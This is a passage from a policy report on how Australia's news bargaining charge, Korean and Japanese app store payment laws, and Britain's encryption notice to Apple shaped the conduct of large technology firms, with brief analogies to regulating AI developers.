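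A platform with A$2 billion of relevant advertising revenue would face a charge of 2.75%, or A$55 million. Payments to any one news company could reduce that charge by at most A$13.75 million. The platform would reach that limit by paying one large publisher about A$9.2 million.

| What the platform does | Paid to publishers | Charge still owed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs no deals | A$0 | A$55.0 million | A$55.0 million |
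| Pays seven large publishers A$30 million between them | A$30.0 million | A$55.0 million | A$85.0 million |
| Pays eight large publishers equally | A$36.7 million | A$0 | A$36.7 million |
| Pays three large publishers up to the limit and five small ones A$1.4 million each | A$34.4 million | A$0 | A$34.4 million |
| Pays eight small publishers equally | A$27.5 million | A$0 | A$27.5 million |

Refusing to deal therefore costs the platform 1.5 to 2 times as much as dealing. Tax probably widens the gap. The ATO states that a platform cannot deduct the charge from its taxable income, but can normally deduct what it pays for content. At Australia's 30% company tax rate, A$34.4 million of deductible payments would cost about A$24 million after tax, less than half of the A$55 million charge.

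The platform with seven deals has a strong reason to sign an eighth, because its A$30 million of payments would then take A$45 million off the charge, even if the eighth deal were tiny. The eight-deal minimum is therefore a weak guarantee for small publishers. State of Digital Publishing, a trade publication, points out that a platform could give 99% of the money to four companies and share the remaining 1% among four others.

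If a platform pays the charge, the money still goes to publishers. According to UTS (2026), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, the government sets aside 10% for the news agency AAP and grants to very small publishers, and divides the rest according to how many editorial staff each applicant employs. Unlike a platform that pays the charge, one that signs deals can choose its partners and ask for something in return, such as rights to use their articles.

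Publishers as a group would receive more if the platform refused to deal (A$55 million in the example, instead of A$34.4 million). A large newspaper group might prefer a refusal. The most it can usefully ask for in a deal is about A$9.2 million, and it would receive more than that from the fund if it employed over 19% of the eligible staff, not counting the extra weight the formula gives to small and regional publishers.

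The bills depend on how the tax office measures advertising revenue. In February, UTS (2026) put the previous year's Australian revenue at A$1.46 billion for Meta and A$1.98 billion for Google, or A$3.44 billion together. At 2.5%, the charge would have been A$86 million, short of Treasury's A$200–250 million. Even A$200 million would require A$8 billion of advertising revenue, and TikTok and LinkedIn are unlikely to make up the difference. The law must therefore cover sales that the firms' published Australian figures leave out. KPMG confirms that the base includes advertising aimed at Australian users even when the buyer and seller are both abroad.

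This gives the platforms a reason to argue over where a sale took place. The law allows the tax office to disregard arrangements that firms make mainly to reduce the charge. The law also bases each year's charge on revenue from two years earlier, so shifting sales abroad would not reduce a platform's bill immediately.

### Duties that a firm can escape by removing a feature

The same hypothetical platform illustrates why the Code failed and the new charge may not. Suppose the platform would lose A$1 billion a year in profit if it left Australia, only A$20 million of it from news. Under the Code, publishers ask for A$40 million. If the platform blocks news instead, it loses A$20 million, which leaves it A$20 million better off than if it had paid. It keeps the other A$980 million either way, so that profit does not affect its decision, however large the Australian market becomes.

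Under the Incentive, a platform that blocked news would still owe A$55 million and would also lose the A$20 million. To escape the charge, it would have to close its Australian service, giving up A$1 billion to save A$55 million. Tying a duty to all of a firm's local business, rather than to a feature it could remove to escape the duty, leaves the firm to choose between complying and giving up the market.

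A platform could still leave Australia for fear that other countries would copy the charge. If countries that account for A$100 billion of its advertising revenue did so, it would owe them A$2.75 billion a year. Leaving would be worthwhile only if it made those countries at least 34 percentage points less likely to copy the charge, which seems implausible. The platform would do better to stay, pay and ask the US government to discourage other countries from copying it.

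The new charge, however, does not guarantee that Australians will see news on Facebook. According to JWS, payments count if they support the production of news, even if none of it appears on the platform. Meta could therefore block news, sign eight deals and still reduce its charge. The Australian government has given up some control over what platforms do in exchange for a payment they cannot easily avoid.

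AI companies mostly fall outside the scheme. The law excludes search services that rely solely or mainly on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but covers conventional search engines that add AI summaries to their results. In the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Peter Stefanovic, News24* (2026), the Assistant Treasurer, Daniel Mulino, said a separate process on copyright would deal with AI companies' use of news.

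A government could apply the same design to AI developers by charging them on local sales and reducing the charge for those that, for example, let its experts test their models. The size of the charge would limit what the government could obtain in return. The GDP-based estimate of Anthropic's Australian sales was about US$0.7 billion a year, so a 2.75% charge would be about US$19 million. A developer might accept outside testing to save that much, but it would not accept a training delay that cost billions. A higher rate would secure larger concessions, up to the point where the developer preferred to leave.

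### The platforms' objection and the government's reply

Meta's main complaint, quoted in AdNews, is that the charge has "no credible connection to news". CCIA, an American trade group whose members include Meta and Google, likewise objects that a platform owes the money even if it carries no news. CCIA also argues that the discount for paying Australian publishers breaks Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, and it wants the US government to prepare a response.

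Mulino answered in August that the narrower base covers "that part of their business that is using the news". This is only partly convincing. Advertising is more closely related to news than Meta's headset sales are, but the charge covers every advertisement on Facebook, including those next to holiday photographs. If news really makes up less than 3% of the feed, most of the advertising revenue has little to do with news.

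The history of the Code gives the government a better argument. A charge that depended on how much news a platform carried would fall to zero when the platform blocked news, which is how Meta escaped the last scheme. Meta objects that the new charge is only weakly connected to the news it carries, but that weak connection makes the charge hard to avoid. The government then has to defend the charge as something close to a tax that pays for journalism, rather than as the price of a product that platforms use.

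Mulino said something close to this in the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, Afternoon Briefing, ABC* (2026), the day after the law passed. He said that technology platforms were undermining the business model that had paid for journalism, that the government would keep none of the money, and that the charge applied to platforms from any country, including TikTok. TikTok's inclusion helps Australia answer the accusation that it is singling out American firms, but the other three companies expected to pay are all American.

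### The platforms' response since August

In its June statement, as reported by AdNews, Meta called the scheme "grossly unfair" and warned of American trade action, but did not threaten to leave Australia or block news there. This fits Meta's incentives, since blocking news would no longer save it money. Gray (2026) wrote in *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* on 21 August that the companies' response remained to be seen. Six days later, UTS was still waiting for them to choose between signing deals and paying the charge.

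The timetable gave Meta and Google little reason to hurry into new deals with publishers. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, report their accounts by calendar year, so their first charge appears to cover 2025, which ended before the law passed. New deals cannot reduce that charge. Google had renewed some of its existing contracts and may be able to count them against it, but Meta had let its own lapse and probably owes the full amount. Returns for 2025 are due by the end of December 2026.

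The second year is the first real test of the scheme. According to the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament*, a deal counts only if the platform completes it before its reporting period ends. Meta and Google therefore have until 31 December 2026 to complete deals that would reduce their second charge.

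## Changing app store rules in Korea and Japan

Meta could avoid paying for news by removing it, because it made little money from news. Apple and Google could not do the same when South Korea and Japan changed the rules on app payments, because their app stores earn most of their money from a share of those payments. Both companies stayed and allowed the alternatives the laws required, but they charged developers so much to use them that few in Japan have found it worthwhile. Korea's regulator eventually fined both companies.

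### Commissions and control of payments

An app store commission is the share of a sale that the store's owner keeps. If a player in Seoul spends 10,000 won on a sword in a mobile game and the commission is 30%, the store keeps 3,000 won and the game's developer gets 7,000. For years 30% was the standard rate at Apple and Google, with 15% for smaller developers and many subscriptions. The stores charge the commission only on digital goods and services, so a shop that sells shoes through an app pays no commission.

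Controlling the payment makes the commission easy to collect. When Apple processes a purchase, it takes its share before passing on the rest, but when the developer takes the payment, Apple has to find out what was sold and then send a bill. Control also protects the commission from competition. If developers are not allowed to mention their own websites in their apps, customers may never learn that the same subscription costs less there.

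### Korea's ban on forced payment systems

South Korea amended its Telecommunications Business Act in 2021 to stop app stores from forcing developers to use a particular payment system. No other country had such a law. The amendment also banned unfair delays in reviewing apps, but it set no limit on commissions.

Google began to allow other payment systems in Korea at the end of 2021. Apple refused to change its store in October 2021 and did not introduce an outside payment option until June 2022, according to earlier posts listed in *South Korea Fines Apple Over App Store* (Tsai, 2026). Both companies then charged a 26% commission on purchases they no longer processed.

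On a 10,000-won sale, a developer using the store's own system paid 3,000 won and kept 7,000. With an outside system, the developer paid the store 2,600 won, a saving of 400 won, but also had to pay a payment processor. If the processor charged 3%, or 300 won, the developer kept 7,100 won, 100 won more than with the store's system. At 4% the saving disappeared, and at 5% the developer lost 100 won by switching.

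Switching was also inconvenient. *Google and Apple fined in South Korea over in-app payment rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apple made developers submit a separate app to offer outside payments, Google limited how they could display prices for different payment methods, and both blocked links to outside websites. The outside option also lacked some functions, such as subscription management, according to *정부, '인앱결제 강제' 구글·애플에 과징금 637억원 부과* (안, 2026). A developer with 1 billion won of yearly sales would have saved 10 million won (about $7,500) if every customer had switched to the 3% processor, which probably would not have covered the cost of building and maintaining a second app.

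The amendment was meant to give developers a real choice of payment system, but they did not get much of one. Switching to a processor that charged 3% saved a developer only 1% of the price, before the cost of a second app. The companies could still argue that they had complied with the law, because developers were free to choose another processor and 4% is a plausible price for processing a payment. On this view, the other 26% paid for distribution and software tools, which developers still used.

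### The fines proposed in 2023 and imposed in 2026

In October 2023 the Korea Communications Commission concluded that Google and Apple had broken the law and proposed fines of up to 68 billion won. Asia Business Daily's *KCC Imposes 68 Billion KRW Fine on Google and Apple* lists 47.5 billion for Google and 20.5 billion for Apple. Lee (2023) reports in *Apple, Google may face $50.4 mn fine over in-app billing in Korea* that critics were already calling the sum a slap on the wrist.

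The companies did not have to pay the fines proposed in the 2023 notice, because it was a preliminary step with no legal effect (Nam, 2026, *Korea fines Google, Apple combined $47.6 mil. over in-app payment practices*). Political disputes over appointments then left the commission without enough members to decide cases for long periods, and in 2025 the government replaced it with the Korea Media and Communications Commission (KMCC). On 28 October 2026, five years after the amendment, the KMCC imposed the first penalties under it, fining Google 42.9 billion won and Apple 20.8 billion won.

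Part of the Apple decision concerned how Apple had calculated its commission from July 2015 to January 2023. It charged foreign developers 30% of the price before value-added tax but charged Korean developers 30% of the price including the tax. On an item that cost the customer 11,000 won, including 1,000 won of tax, a foreign developer paid 3,000 won and a Korean developer paid 3,300 won.

Delay was profitable for the companies even though they eventually lost, because their combined fines of about $47.6 million were small compared with the commissions at stake. If the law had forced commissions down by ten percentage points, the companies would have given up the same amount on 637 billion won (about $476 million) of sales. That is about $95 million of sales a year over five years, and Koreans spend billions of dollars a year on apps.

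The KMCC's orders may matter more than its fines. Apple and Google have three months from receiving them to allow links to outside payment pages, so the deadline is around the end of January 2027. They must also give clearer reasons when they delay a review. Nam writes that the companies must revise their commission structures, while Stanciuc writes that the law leaves the rate to the stores and developers. Both may be right if the KMCC can object to how the companies charge but cannot set a figure. In that case, Apple could allow links and charge nearly as much for them as before.

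Apple told the Associated Press that its practices comply with Korean law and that it is considering its legal options. Google had announced in March 2026 that it would allow external payments and lower its fees from 31 December, and it regretted that the KMCC had not fully considered its efforts. Nam also reports worries about a trade dispute with the United States, which has pressed Korea over other platform bills. The KMCC answered that it treats domestic and foreign companies alike. Digital Policy Alert's *KCC investigation into Google, Apple and One Store over enforcing payment systems* gives that claim some support, since One Store is a Korean company.

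### Japan's smartphone law

Japan had more time to learn from other countries. It passed its Mobile Software Competition Act in 2024, and the Act took full effect on 18 December 2025. Clifford Chance's *Japan to Implement New Ex-Ante Regulations on Mobile OS, App Stores, Browsers* (2024) compares it to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which also sets out in advance what the largest platforms may not do. The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), the competition regulator, designated Apple, its subsidiary iTunes K.K. and Google under the Act in March 2025.

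A designated company may not prevent other firms from offering app stores on its phones. It may not stop developers from using other payment systems, telling customers about offers on their websites, or using browser engines other than its own. It may not treat developers unfairly, and it must let users choose a default browser and search engine. It can restrict some of these freedoms to protect security, privacy or children, but only if no milder measure would work.

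For the main app store violations, the JFTC can order a company to pay 20% of its relevant sales in Japan, or 30% for a repeat violation. It can also order the company to stop the violation. Designated companies must report on how they comply.

The JFTC discussed compliance with the companies before the law took effect. It also published guidelines in July 2025, which Wolters Kluwer's *Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act Grows its Guidelines* (2025) says go further than other regulators went. RIETI's *Competition Policy for Smartphones* says the result combines European-style rules made in advance with the Japanese practice of working out details with the regulated firms. The government will review the law after three years.

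Apple (2025) announced its terms for Japan the day before the deadline. The store commission fell to 10% for most developers, including small businesses, while others pay 21%. Using Apple's payment system costs another 5%. The table shows what a developer on the higher rate keeps from a ¥10,000 sale, ignoring tax and assuming that an outside processor charges 3%.

| How the customer pays | Apple's charge | Outside processor | Developer keeps |
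| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple's system, at the old 30% rate | ¥3,000 | ¥0 | ¥7,000 |
| Apple's system, new terms | ¥2,600 | ¥0 | ¥7,400 |
| Another system inside the app | ¥2,100 | ¥300 | ¥7,600 |
| A link to the developer's website | ¥1,500 | ¥300 | ¥8,200 |
| An app from another store | ¥500 | ¥300 | ¥9,200, less the other store's commission |

A developer who changes nothing gains ¥400. Switching to another payment system inside the app adds only ¥200, and the developer must still offer Apple's system alongside it. Using a link instead saves more. Apple's total charge for a purchase through its own system is now 26%, the same rate Korean developers paid when they handled the payment themselves.

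Google also widened its payment options and added choice screens. heise online's *Japan* puts the two companies' commissions on external sales at 15–20%. In June 2026, ケータイ Watch's *Google Playが手数料値下げ、サブスクは10%・独自決済や外部決済も可能に* reported that Google planned to cut its subscription commission to 10% and let developers use their own or external payment systems.

### Use of the alternatives in 2026

In a joint statement in February, JOGA's *スマホソフトウェア競争促進法が全面施行* (2026), seven industry groups welcomed one change: both companies now let developers mention prices and offers on their own websites without charge, as long as the app contains no link. But the groups said the fees on links left developers no financial reason to use them. They asked for the same terms as in the United States, where neither company was in practice charging for links.

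Eight groups then surveyed developers in July and August. In JOGA's *Apple、Google の新規約（スマホ法施行後）の利用状況アンケートの集計結果のご報告* (2026), 94% of respondents did not use an alternative store and 91% did not use another payment system inside their apps. About 85% did not use payment links on iPhones, and 88% did not on Android. More respondents used the free text notices, with 41% using them on iPhones and 35% on Android.

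The survey had only 34 responses, from 30 firms that chose to take part, and the groups behind it want stricter enforcement. However, two-thirds of respondents already took payments on websites outside their apps, so these developers were probably more interested in alternatives than most. Of those who did not use another payment system in the app, 71% gave the lack of savings on fees as a reason, which fits the arithmetic. The most common reason for avoiding alternative stores was that the stores had too few users.

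Some developers said their position had worsened. In ten of the 34 responses, developers reported that Apple had objected to links to official information sites that their apps had carried before the law took effect, and in nine of those cases the developer removed the link. One respondent complained that a page could count as steering customers to outside payment if it contained a link to a web shop. Another objected to the requirement to add a function that tracks sales made through links. But one welcomed the extra payment methods and found the companies more helpful than before.

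The JFTC published the first compliance reports in February 2026 without its own assessment, according to MLex's *Texts of Apple, Google compliance reports to JFTC* (2026). In its guidelines, the JFTC asks companies to explain to developers why their fees are reasonable given what developers get from the store. In April, the business association 新経済連盟 complained in *「スマホソフトウェア競争促進法に基づく遵守報告書」に対する意見* (2026) that the reports did not explain this properly. After the second reports in July, the JFTC invited comments and tips about suspected violations.

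The Coalition for App Fairness, which lobbies for app developers, wants the JFTC to go further. In its letter of 21 August, *Apple and Google Compliance Reports Under Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act* (2026), the coalition argued that neither company would comply until the JFTC brought a case and a court upheld it. When the letter was sent, the law had been in full effect for eight months without a formal order against either company.

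### Apple's security argument

Apple objects that outside stores and payments expose users to malware, fraud and scams. It reviews apps in its own store more thoroughly than apps distributed elsewhere, and it cannot refund a purchase that another company processed. It also points out that similar rules in Europe brought pornography apps to the iPhone.

In response, Japan let Apple keep some protections. Apple checks every iPhone app for known malware, including those from other stores, and decides which stores may operate. Apps in its children's category cannot link to outside payment pages, and neither can any app from its store when the user is under 13. Users under 18 must involve a parent before paying outside Apple's system. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japanese regulator balances cybersecurity, competition concerns in MSCA implementation guidelines* approved of the allowance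 for security reviews and encouraged other countries to copy it.

The legal scholar 石井 is less satisfied. In *スマホ新法を巡る諸問題*, 石井 argues that customers may choose badly when they face an unfamiliar payment page, and that the law contains no consumer protection of its own. 石井 also argues that free access to Apple's platform would let competitors profit from Apple's investments.

The security objection supports malware checks and parental controls, but not a 15% commission, which does not make a payment page any safer. Only the investment argument can justify the commission, and the question then is how much Apple may charge. The Coalition for App Fairness notes that an American appeals court has limited Apple's commission on linked purchases to the costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for coordinating the links. If the commission were zero in Japan, the developer in the table would keep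 ¥9,700 from a linked sale.

### Why the results differed

Korea's amendment was a brief provision that banned app stores from forcing developers to use a particular payment system, and companies could meet its wording by permitting a second one. Japan's law covers more ways of blocking competition and requires regular reports. It also covers links, which Korean developers got only through the 2026 orders. Neither law sets a price, and both companies used their prices to keep the alternatives unattractive. A frontier developer could do the same if a government required it to give outside researchers access to a model. It could charge a high fee, offer a version without important functions, or take months to approve each request.

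Japan's penalties are much larger than Korea's, which are capped at 3% of related revenue. Suppose a store earns $100 million a year in commissions and would lose $25 million of that by opening up payments. Korea's maximum fine of $3 million would not change its decision. Japan's surcharge would be $20 million for each year of the violation, which is still less than the store would lose by complying, but the 30% rate for repeat violations would bring it to $30 million. Either penalty would have much less effect if the regulator never imposed it.

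Advance talks probably helped Japan get new terms on the day its law took effect, while Korea needed five years to reach a binding order. Developers could not see what the regulator was asking for in those talks, though. One survey respondent accepted that some negotiation had to be private but still wanted to know what the JFTC thought of the fees.

Neither company could credibly threaten to leave. MLex's *Japan's watchdog under pressure after disappointing Apple, Google mobile reports* puts Japan's app market at $16.5 billion. If half of those sales went through Apple and the law cut its commission by 15 percentage points, Apple would lose about $1.2 billion a year. Apple sells more than $25 billion of products and services a year in Japan, and it would lose most of those sales by withdrawing.

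### When a local change is enough

Apple and Google applied their Korean changes only in Korea and their Japanese changes only in Japan. This was easy because their stores already sort users and apps by country. Apple's new commissions apply to iPhone apps in Japan, so a Tokyo game company still pays the usual rates on sales in Paris. Since the Japanese law covers smartphones, Apple also left the iPad out of its fee cut, according to one survey respondent, although many games run on both devices.

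A change that a company makes in only one country can fully succeed when the people the government wants to help are in that country. Japan could help developers selling to Japanese customers without Apple lowering its fees in France. Similarly, a rule requiring an AI company to handle complaints from local users could succeed even if it applied only locally, but a rule against model theft has to work abroad too.

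The rules can succeed even if few developers use the alternatives, because a store may cut its own fees to avoid losing customers. This may have happened to some extent in Japan, where a developer on the standard rate now pays Apple 26% instead of 30%. In Korea, the 26% option did not lower fees for developers who stayed with the store's payment system. A regulator could therefore judge compliance mainly by the total developers pay, and treat the number who have switched as a secondary measure.

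## Demanding access to encrypted data in the United Kingdom

In January 2025 the British government ordered Apple to keep the ability to read encrypted files belonging to its users anywhere in the world. This demand was much wider than those of Korea and Japan, which concerned how Apple treats developers who sell to local customers. Apple stopped offering the encryption feature to new users in Britain, and the US government pressed Britain not to demand access to Americans' data. Britain then issued a second order limited to British users, which Apple is challenging before a tribunal.

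### Who holds the keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Cloud companies encrypt most of what they store, but they usually keep the keys. If the police bring Apple a warrant for a suspect's photographs, Apple can unscramble them and hand them over. With end-to-end encryption, users' devices create and hold the keys. The company cannot read the data it stores, so even with a warrant it can give the police only the scrambled version.

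Advanced Data Protection (ADP) is an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most data in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The table combines the accounts in *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) and MacAnorak's *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (2026).

| Data in iCloud | Who holds the keys under standard protection | Who holds the keys with ADP |
| --- | --- | --- |
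| Passwords, health data | The user's devices | The user's devices |
| Phone backups, stored files, photos, notes | Apple | The user's devices |
| Mail, contacts, calendars | Apple | Apple |

Backups are especially useful to investigators because they copy much of what is on a phone. Under Apple's standard protection, a backup includes the key to the user's stored iMessages, which Apple could not otherwise read. With Advanced Data Protection (ADP) turned on, Apple can read neither the backup nor the messages, so it cannot recover the data of a user who loses both their devices and their recovery key.

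### How a technical capability notice works

A technical capability notice is an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's main surveillance law. According to *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026), it obliges a company to develop and maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives later. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance.

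Before giving a company a notice, the Home Secretary must consider whether compliance is technically feasible, what it would cost, how much the notice would help and how many users it would affect. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must approve the notice. The company can ask for a review and then go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases. The company may not reveal that the notice exists without the Home Secretary's permission.

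### From a worldwide demand to a British one

The Washington Post reported the first notice on 7 February 2025. According to court documents described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice covered several kinds of iCloud data, whether or not users had turned on Advanced Data Protection, and required Apple to remove encryption where "reasonably practicable". Computer Weekly also reports that, according to a court filing, the notice would apply to customers anywhere in the world. These documents are not conclusive, because the tribunal planned to hear the case on "assumed facts", which the parties accept only for the sake of argument. But press reports and American officials also described a demand that applied outside Britain.

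Later that month Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain. It told existing users that they would get "a period of time" to turn the feature off if they wanted to keep their iCloud accounts, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

Withdrawing ADP from Britain could not satisfy a demand for access to accounts in other countries, so Apple also challenged the notice at the tribunal. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. The tribunal refused, writing that holding a hearing entirely in secret would have been "a truly extraordinary step" (Singh and Johnson, 2025, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*).

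The US government had already objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote in February 2025 that a back door into Americans' encrypted data would violate their privacy and give hostile hackers an opening. President Trump compared the demand to something "you hear about with China". Britain also had a data-sharing agreement with the United States that bars each country from targeting the other's citizens, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*. The notice did not necessarily break the agreement, since Britain could gain access to every account without using it to target Americans, but Americans would have had to rely on British restraint.

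In July a British official told the Financial Times that the vice-president was "very annoyed" and that the Home Office would "basically" have to back down. On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data.

Britain retreated only partially. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new notice in September, and other reports said it covered only British users. (The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters report, dates the second notice to July.) Two senior British figures told the Financial Times that the US government was no longer pressing Britain to rescind the order. Days later, with both sides' agreement, the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change in circumstances".

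Apple filed a new claim in July 2026. It is unclear why Apple waited about ten months, though the review that a company can request before going to the tribunal may explain some of the delay.

### The judgment of November 2026

Before the tribunal could consider whether the notice was lawful, it had to decide whether anyone could say in open court that the notice existed. The government's policy is to "neither confirm nor deny" such orders. It reasons that if officials denied false reports and stayed silent about true ones, their silence would confirm the true ones. The policy had survived one challenge in February 2026, when the information regulator, the ICO, upheld the Home Office's refusal to answer a freedom of information request about the Apple notice (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

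On 19 November the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. Stanciuc's *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (2026) reports that they also found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice. The Home Office said its leak investigations had found no government source, but gave the judges no details of them. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) adds that the government produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done any harm. Keenan and Basri describe the ruling as the first time a court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

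The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the tribunal can decide two of them entirely in public: whether the power covers interception outside the UK, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on the second point, it may be able to offer ADP in the UK again. Apple also argues that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its purpose requires.

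The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The tribunal had listed a related claim by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty for December 2026, but all sides agreed that this date was no longer practical.

### What each side obtained

The Home Office got much of what it wanted inside Britain. New iPhone users there cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection, so Apple holds the keys to their backups and can answer a warrant. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) concludes that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the feature. Meta's removal of news in Canada had the opposite result, because it left publishers without Meta's money. Whether a withdrawal defeats a rule therefore depends on whether the government wants the firm to provide something or to stop providing it.

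The access is incomplete because people who turned on ADP before February 2025 still have it. They cared enough about encryption to enable an optional setting, and they presumably include some of the suspects whose data the police most want to read. By 21 November 2026, 21 months after the withdrawal, Apple had set no deadline for them to turn ADP off, and it has little reason to set one while its case is pending.

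Outside Britain the demand failed. A suspect in Lyon can still turn on ADP, and Apple still cannot read the files it protects.

Withdrawing ADP cost Apple little. The company does not charge for the feature, so it lost no subscriptions, and few people are likely to give up an iPhone over an optional setting. It also kept one design for the rest of the world. The harm falls mainly on new British users, because a thief who breaks into Apple's systems could now steal readable copies of their backups. They have the same protection as users elsewhere who leave ADP off, but they cannot turn it on.

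The United States reportedly eased its pressure after Britain confined the notice to British users. In February 2025, during an argument about free speech, Vice President Vance had said that "what the British do in their own country is up to them", although he also complained about British rules that affected American companies. An American firm that appeals to its government may therefore get help against a foreign rule's reach into the United States but have to fight the rule's local application alone.

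The failed half of the demand is more relevant to a government that wants to influence AI developers, because rules on training or securing a model would also change what a company does for users everywhere. The comparison is imperfect, since testing a model for dangerous abilities does not expose Americans' private files. The US government might still object to the cost for American companies, but it would not have the privacy argument that worked so well against the first notice.

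### Threats to leave over message scanning

WhatsApp and Signal had quarrelled with the British government earlier and more publicly over the Online Safety Act 2023. The bill gave Ofcom, the communications regulator, the power to require a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. An end-to-end encrypted service cannot scan messages on its servers, so it would have to check them on the user's phone before encrypting them. Both companies argued that this would destroy the privacy that encryption provides.

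In February 2023 Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, said Signal would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption. The next month Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said his company would refuse to comply even if Britain blocked the app. He pointed out that 98% of WhatsApp's users lived outside Britain.

Cathcart's figure makes the threat fairly credible. Suppose that WhatsApp could comply only by weakening encryption for everyone and that all its users are equally valuable. It would lose more by complying than by leaving Britain if just over 2% of its users outside Britain left in protest. If a British user is worth three times as much as a foreign one, the threshold rises to about 6%. Signal has even less to lose in Britain, because it is a non-profit that depends largely on donations and sells no advertising.

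Ring-fencing is also harder for messages than for storage. A backup has a single owner, whom Apple can treat as British, but a conversation can include people in other countries. If someone in London messages someone in Toronto, scanning everything on the London phone would also expose the messages sent from Toronto.

The government reassured the companies but kept the power to require scanning. In September 2023 a minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was "technically feasible" and where the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, insisted that the bill had not changed. Parliament passed it with the scanning power intact, so later governments inherited that power. Both apps stayed in the UK, and neither side's threat was tested.

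Apple made a similar threat in July 2023, when it said it would remove FaceTime and iMessage from Britain rather than weaken them to comply with planned changes to the Investigatory Powers Act. Parliament passed a version of the changes in 2024, and Apple kept both services. When the government demanded access to encrypted data in 2025, Apple withdrew only an optional storage setting. An official should take a threat to remove a whole service seriously but expect the firm to look first for something smaller to remove.

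### The case for access and the case against it

The argument for police access starts with a comparison to ordinary warrants. After the November ruling, a government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". The spokesperson added that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice only required it to remain able to do so. The second point has some merit, because Apple could answer warrants for most people's backups before it introduced ADP at the end of 2022.

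Child abuse cases are the hardest for opponents of access to answer. If Apple cannot read the data it stores, it cannot search its servers for known abuse images, so any check has to happen on the user's device. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and shelved it the following year after criticism (Martin, 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*).

Investigators can also hack a suspect's phone, but to keep the method working, their agency can't tell the manufacturer about the flaw it exploits, which leaves other people's phones exposed to the same attack. Two senior technical specialists at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, made a version of this argument in 2018 while calling for a more informed debate about lawful access.

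The security argument against these demands is that a company cannot build a way into encrypted data that only honest governments can use. Someone can steal the keys, bribe an employee or trick the company with a forged request. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. If Apple built a way into ADP for Britain, it could also no longer tell less democratic governments that it was unable to give them access.

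This argument is much stronger against the first notice than the second. Worldwide access would have weakened the protection of journalists and dissidents in countries with no say in British law, and Apple would have had to change a system designed to keep Apple itself out. The second notice appears to leave new British users with standard iCloud protection, which Apple already provides around the world and presumably considers safe enough for most people. This is still a real loss for a British lawyer or reporter with good reason to want stronger protection.

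The value of access is hard to judge from outside government. Careful criminals can keep their files off iCloud, although the GCHQ specialists doubted that offenders would switch services once they knew that access existed. The best evidence would be the number of serious cases in which ADP stopped the police from getting something they needed. The Home Office could not easily publish that number to defend the notice while it refused to acknowledge that the notice existed.

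### The cost of a secret demand

There are good reasons to keep some surveillance secret. A suspect who learns that the police can read a particular account will stop using it. The government's lawyer told the tribunal that abandoning the policy would give "material assistance to hostile actors".

Secrecy could also have made it easier for Apple to comply, because a firm has less to fear from a precedent that other governments never hear about. But a company can hardly hide that it has withdrawn a feature across a whole country. Once Apple had turned ADP off for new British users, hostile actors knew roughly what they needed to know, whether or not the Home Office confirmed the reason. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security quoted by Martin, argues that an order that can take encryption away from millions of people is unlike a live operation and does not deserve the same protection.

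Secrecy weakened the government's position in public. For 21 months ministers could not explain why they wanted the access, what safeguards applied or why the first notice had reached beyond Britain. Apple could not confirm why it had withdrawn ADP, but it could say it had never built a back door and never would. American politicians could describe the demand as they liked. Tim Stevens of King's College London told Martin's publication that officials who routinely refuse to comment cannot shape the coverage once a secret leaks.

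The policy also kept the order from British scrutiny more effectively than from American officials. In 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, declined to answer a question about it in Parliament. Yet Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US attorney general, the vice-president and their staff, according to a letter from two members of the US Congress that the tribunal quotes. The tribunal counted this permission as a departure from the government's own policy (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). It would have been more useful for MPs to ask whether a worldwide demand was worth a dispute with Washington before that dispute began.

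The scanning power in the Online Safety Act suggests a better approach. Parliament debated it and companies made their threats in public, and ministers had to say when they would use it. Britain could also pass a public law requiring cloud companies to be able to answer warrants for British accounts, and keep only the individual warrants secret. Apple might still withdraw features, but voters would know which rule had caused this and ministers could defend it.

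## Using merger review and competition law in Britain and Canada

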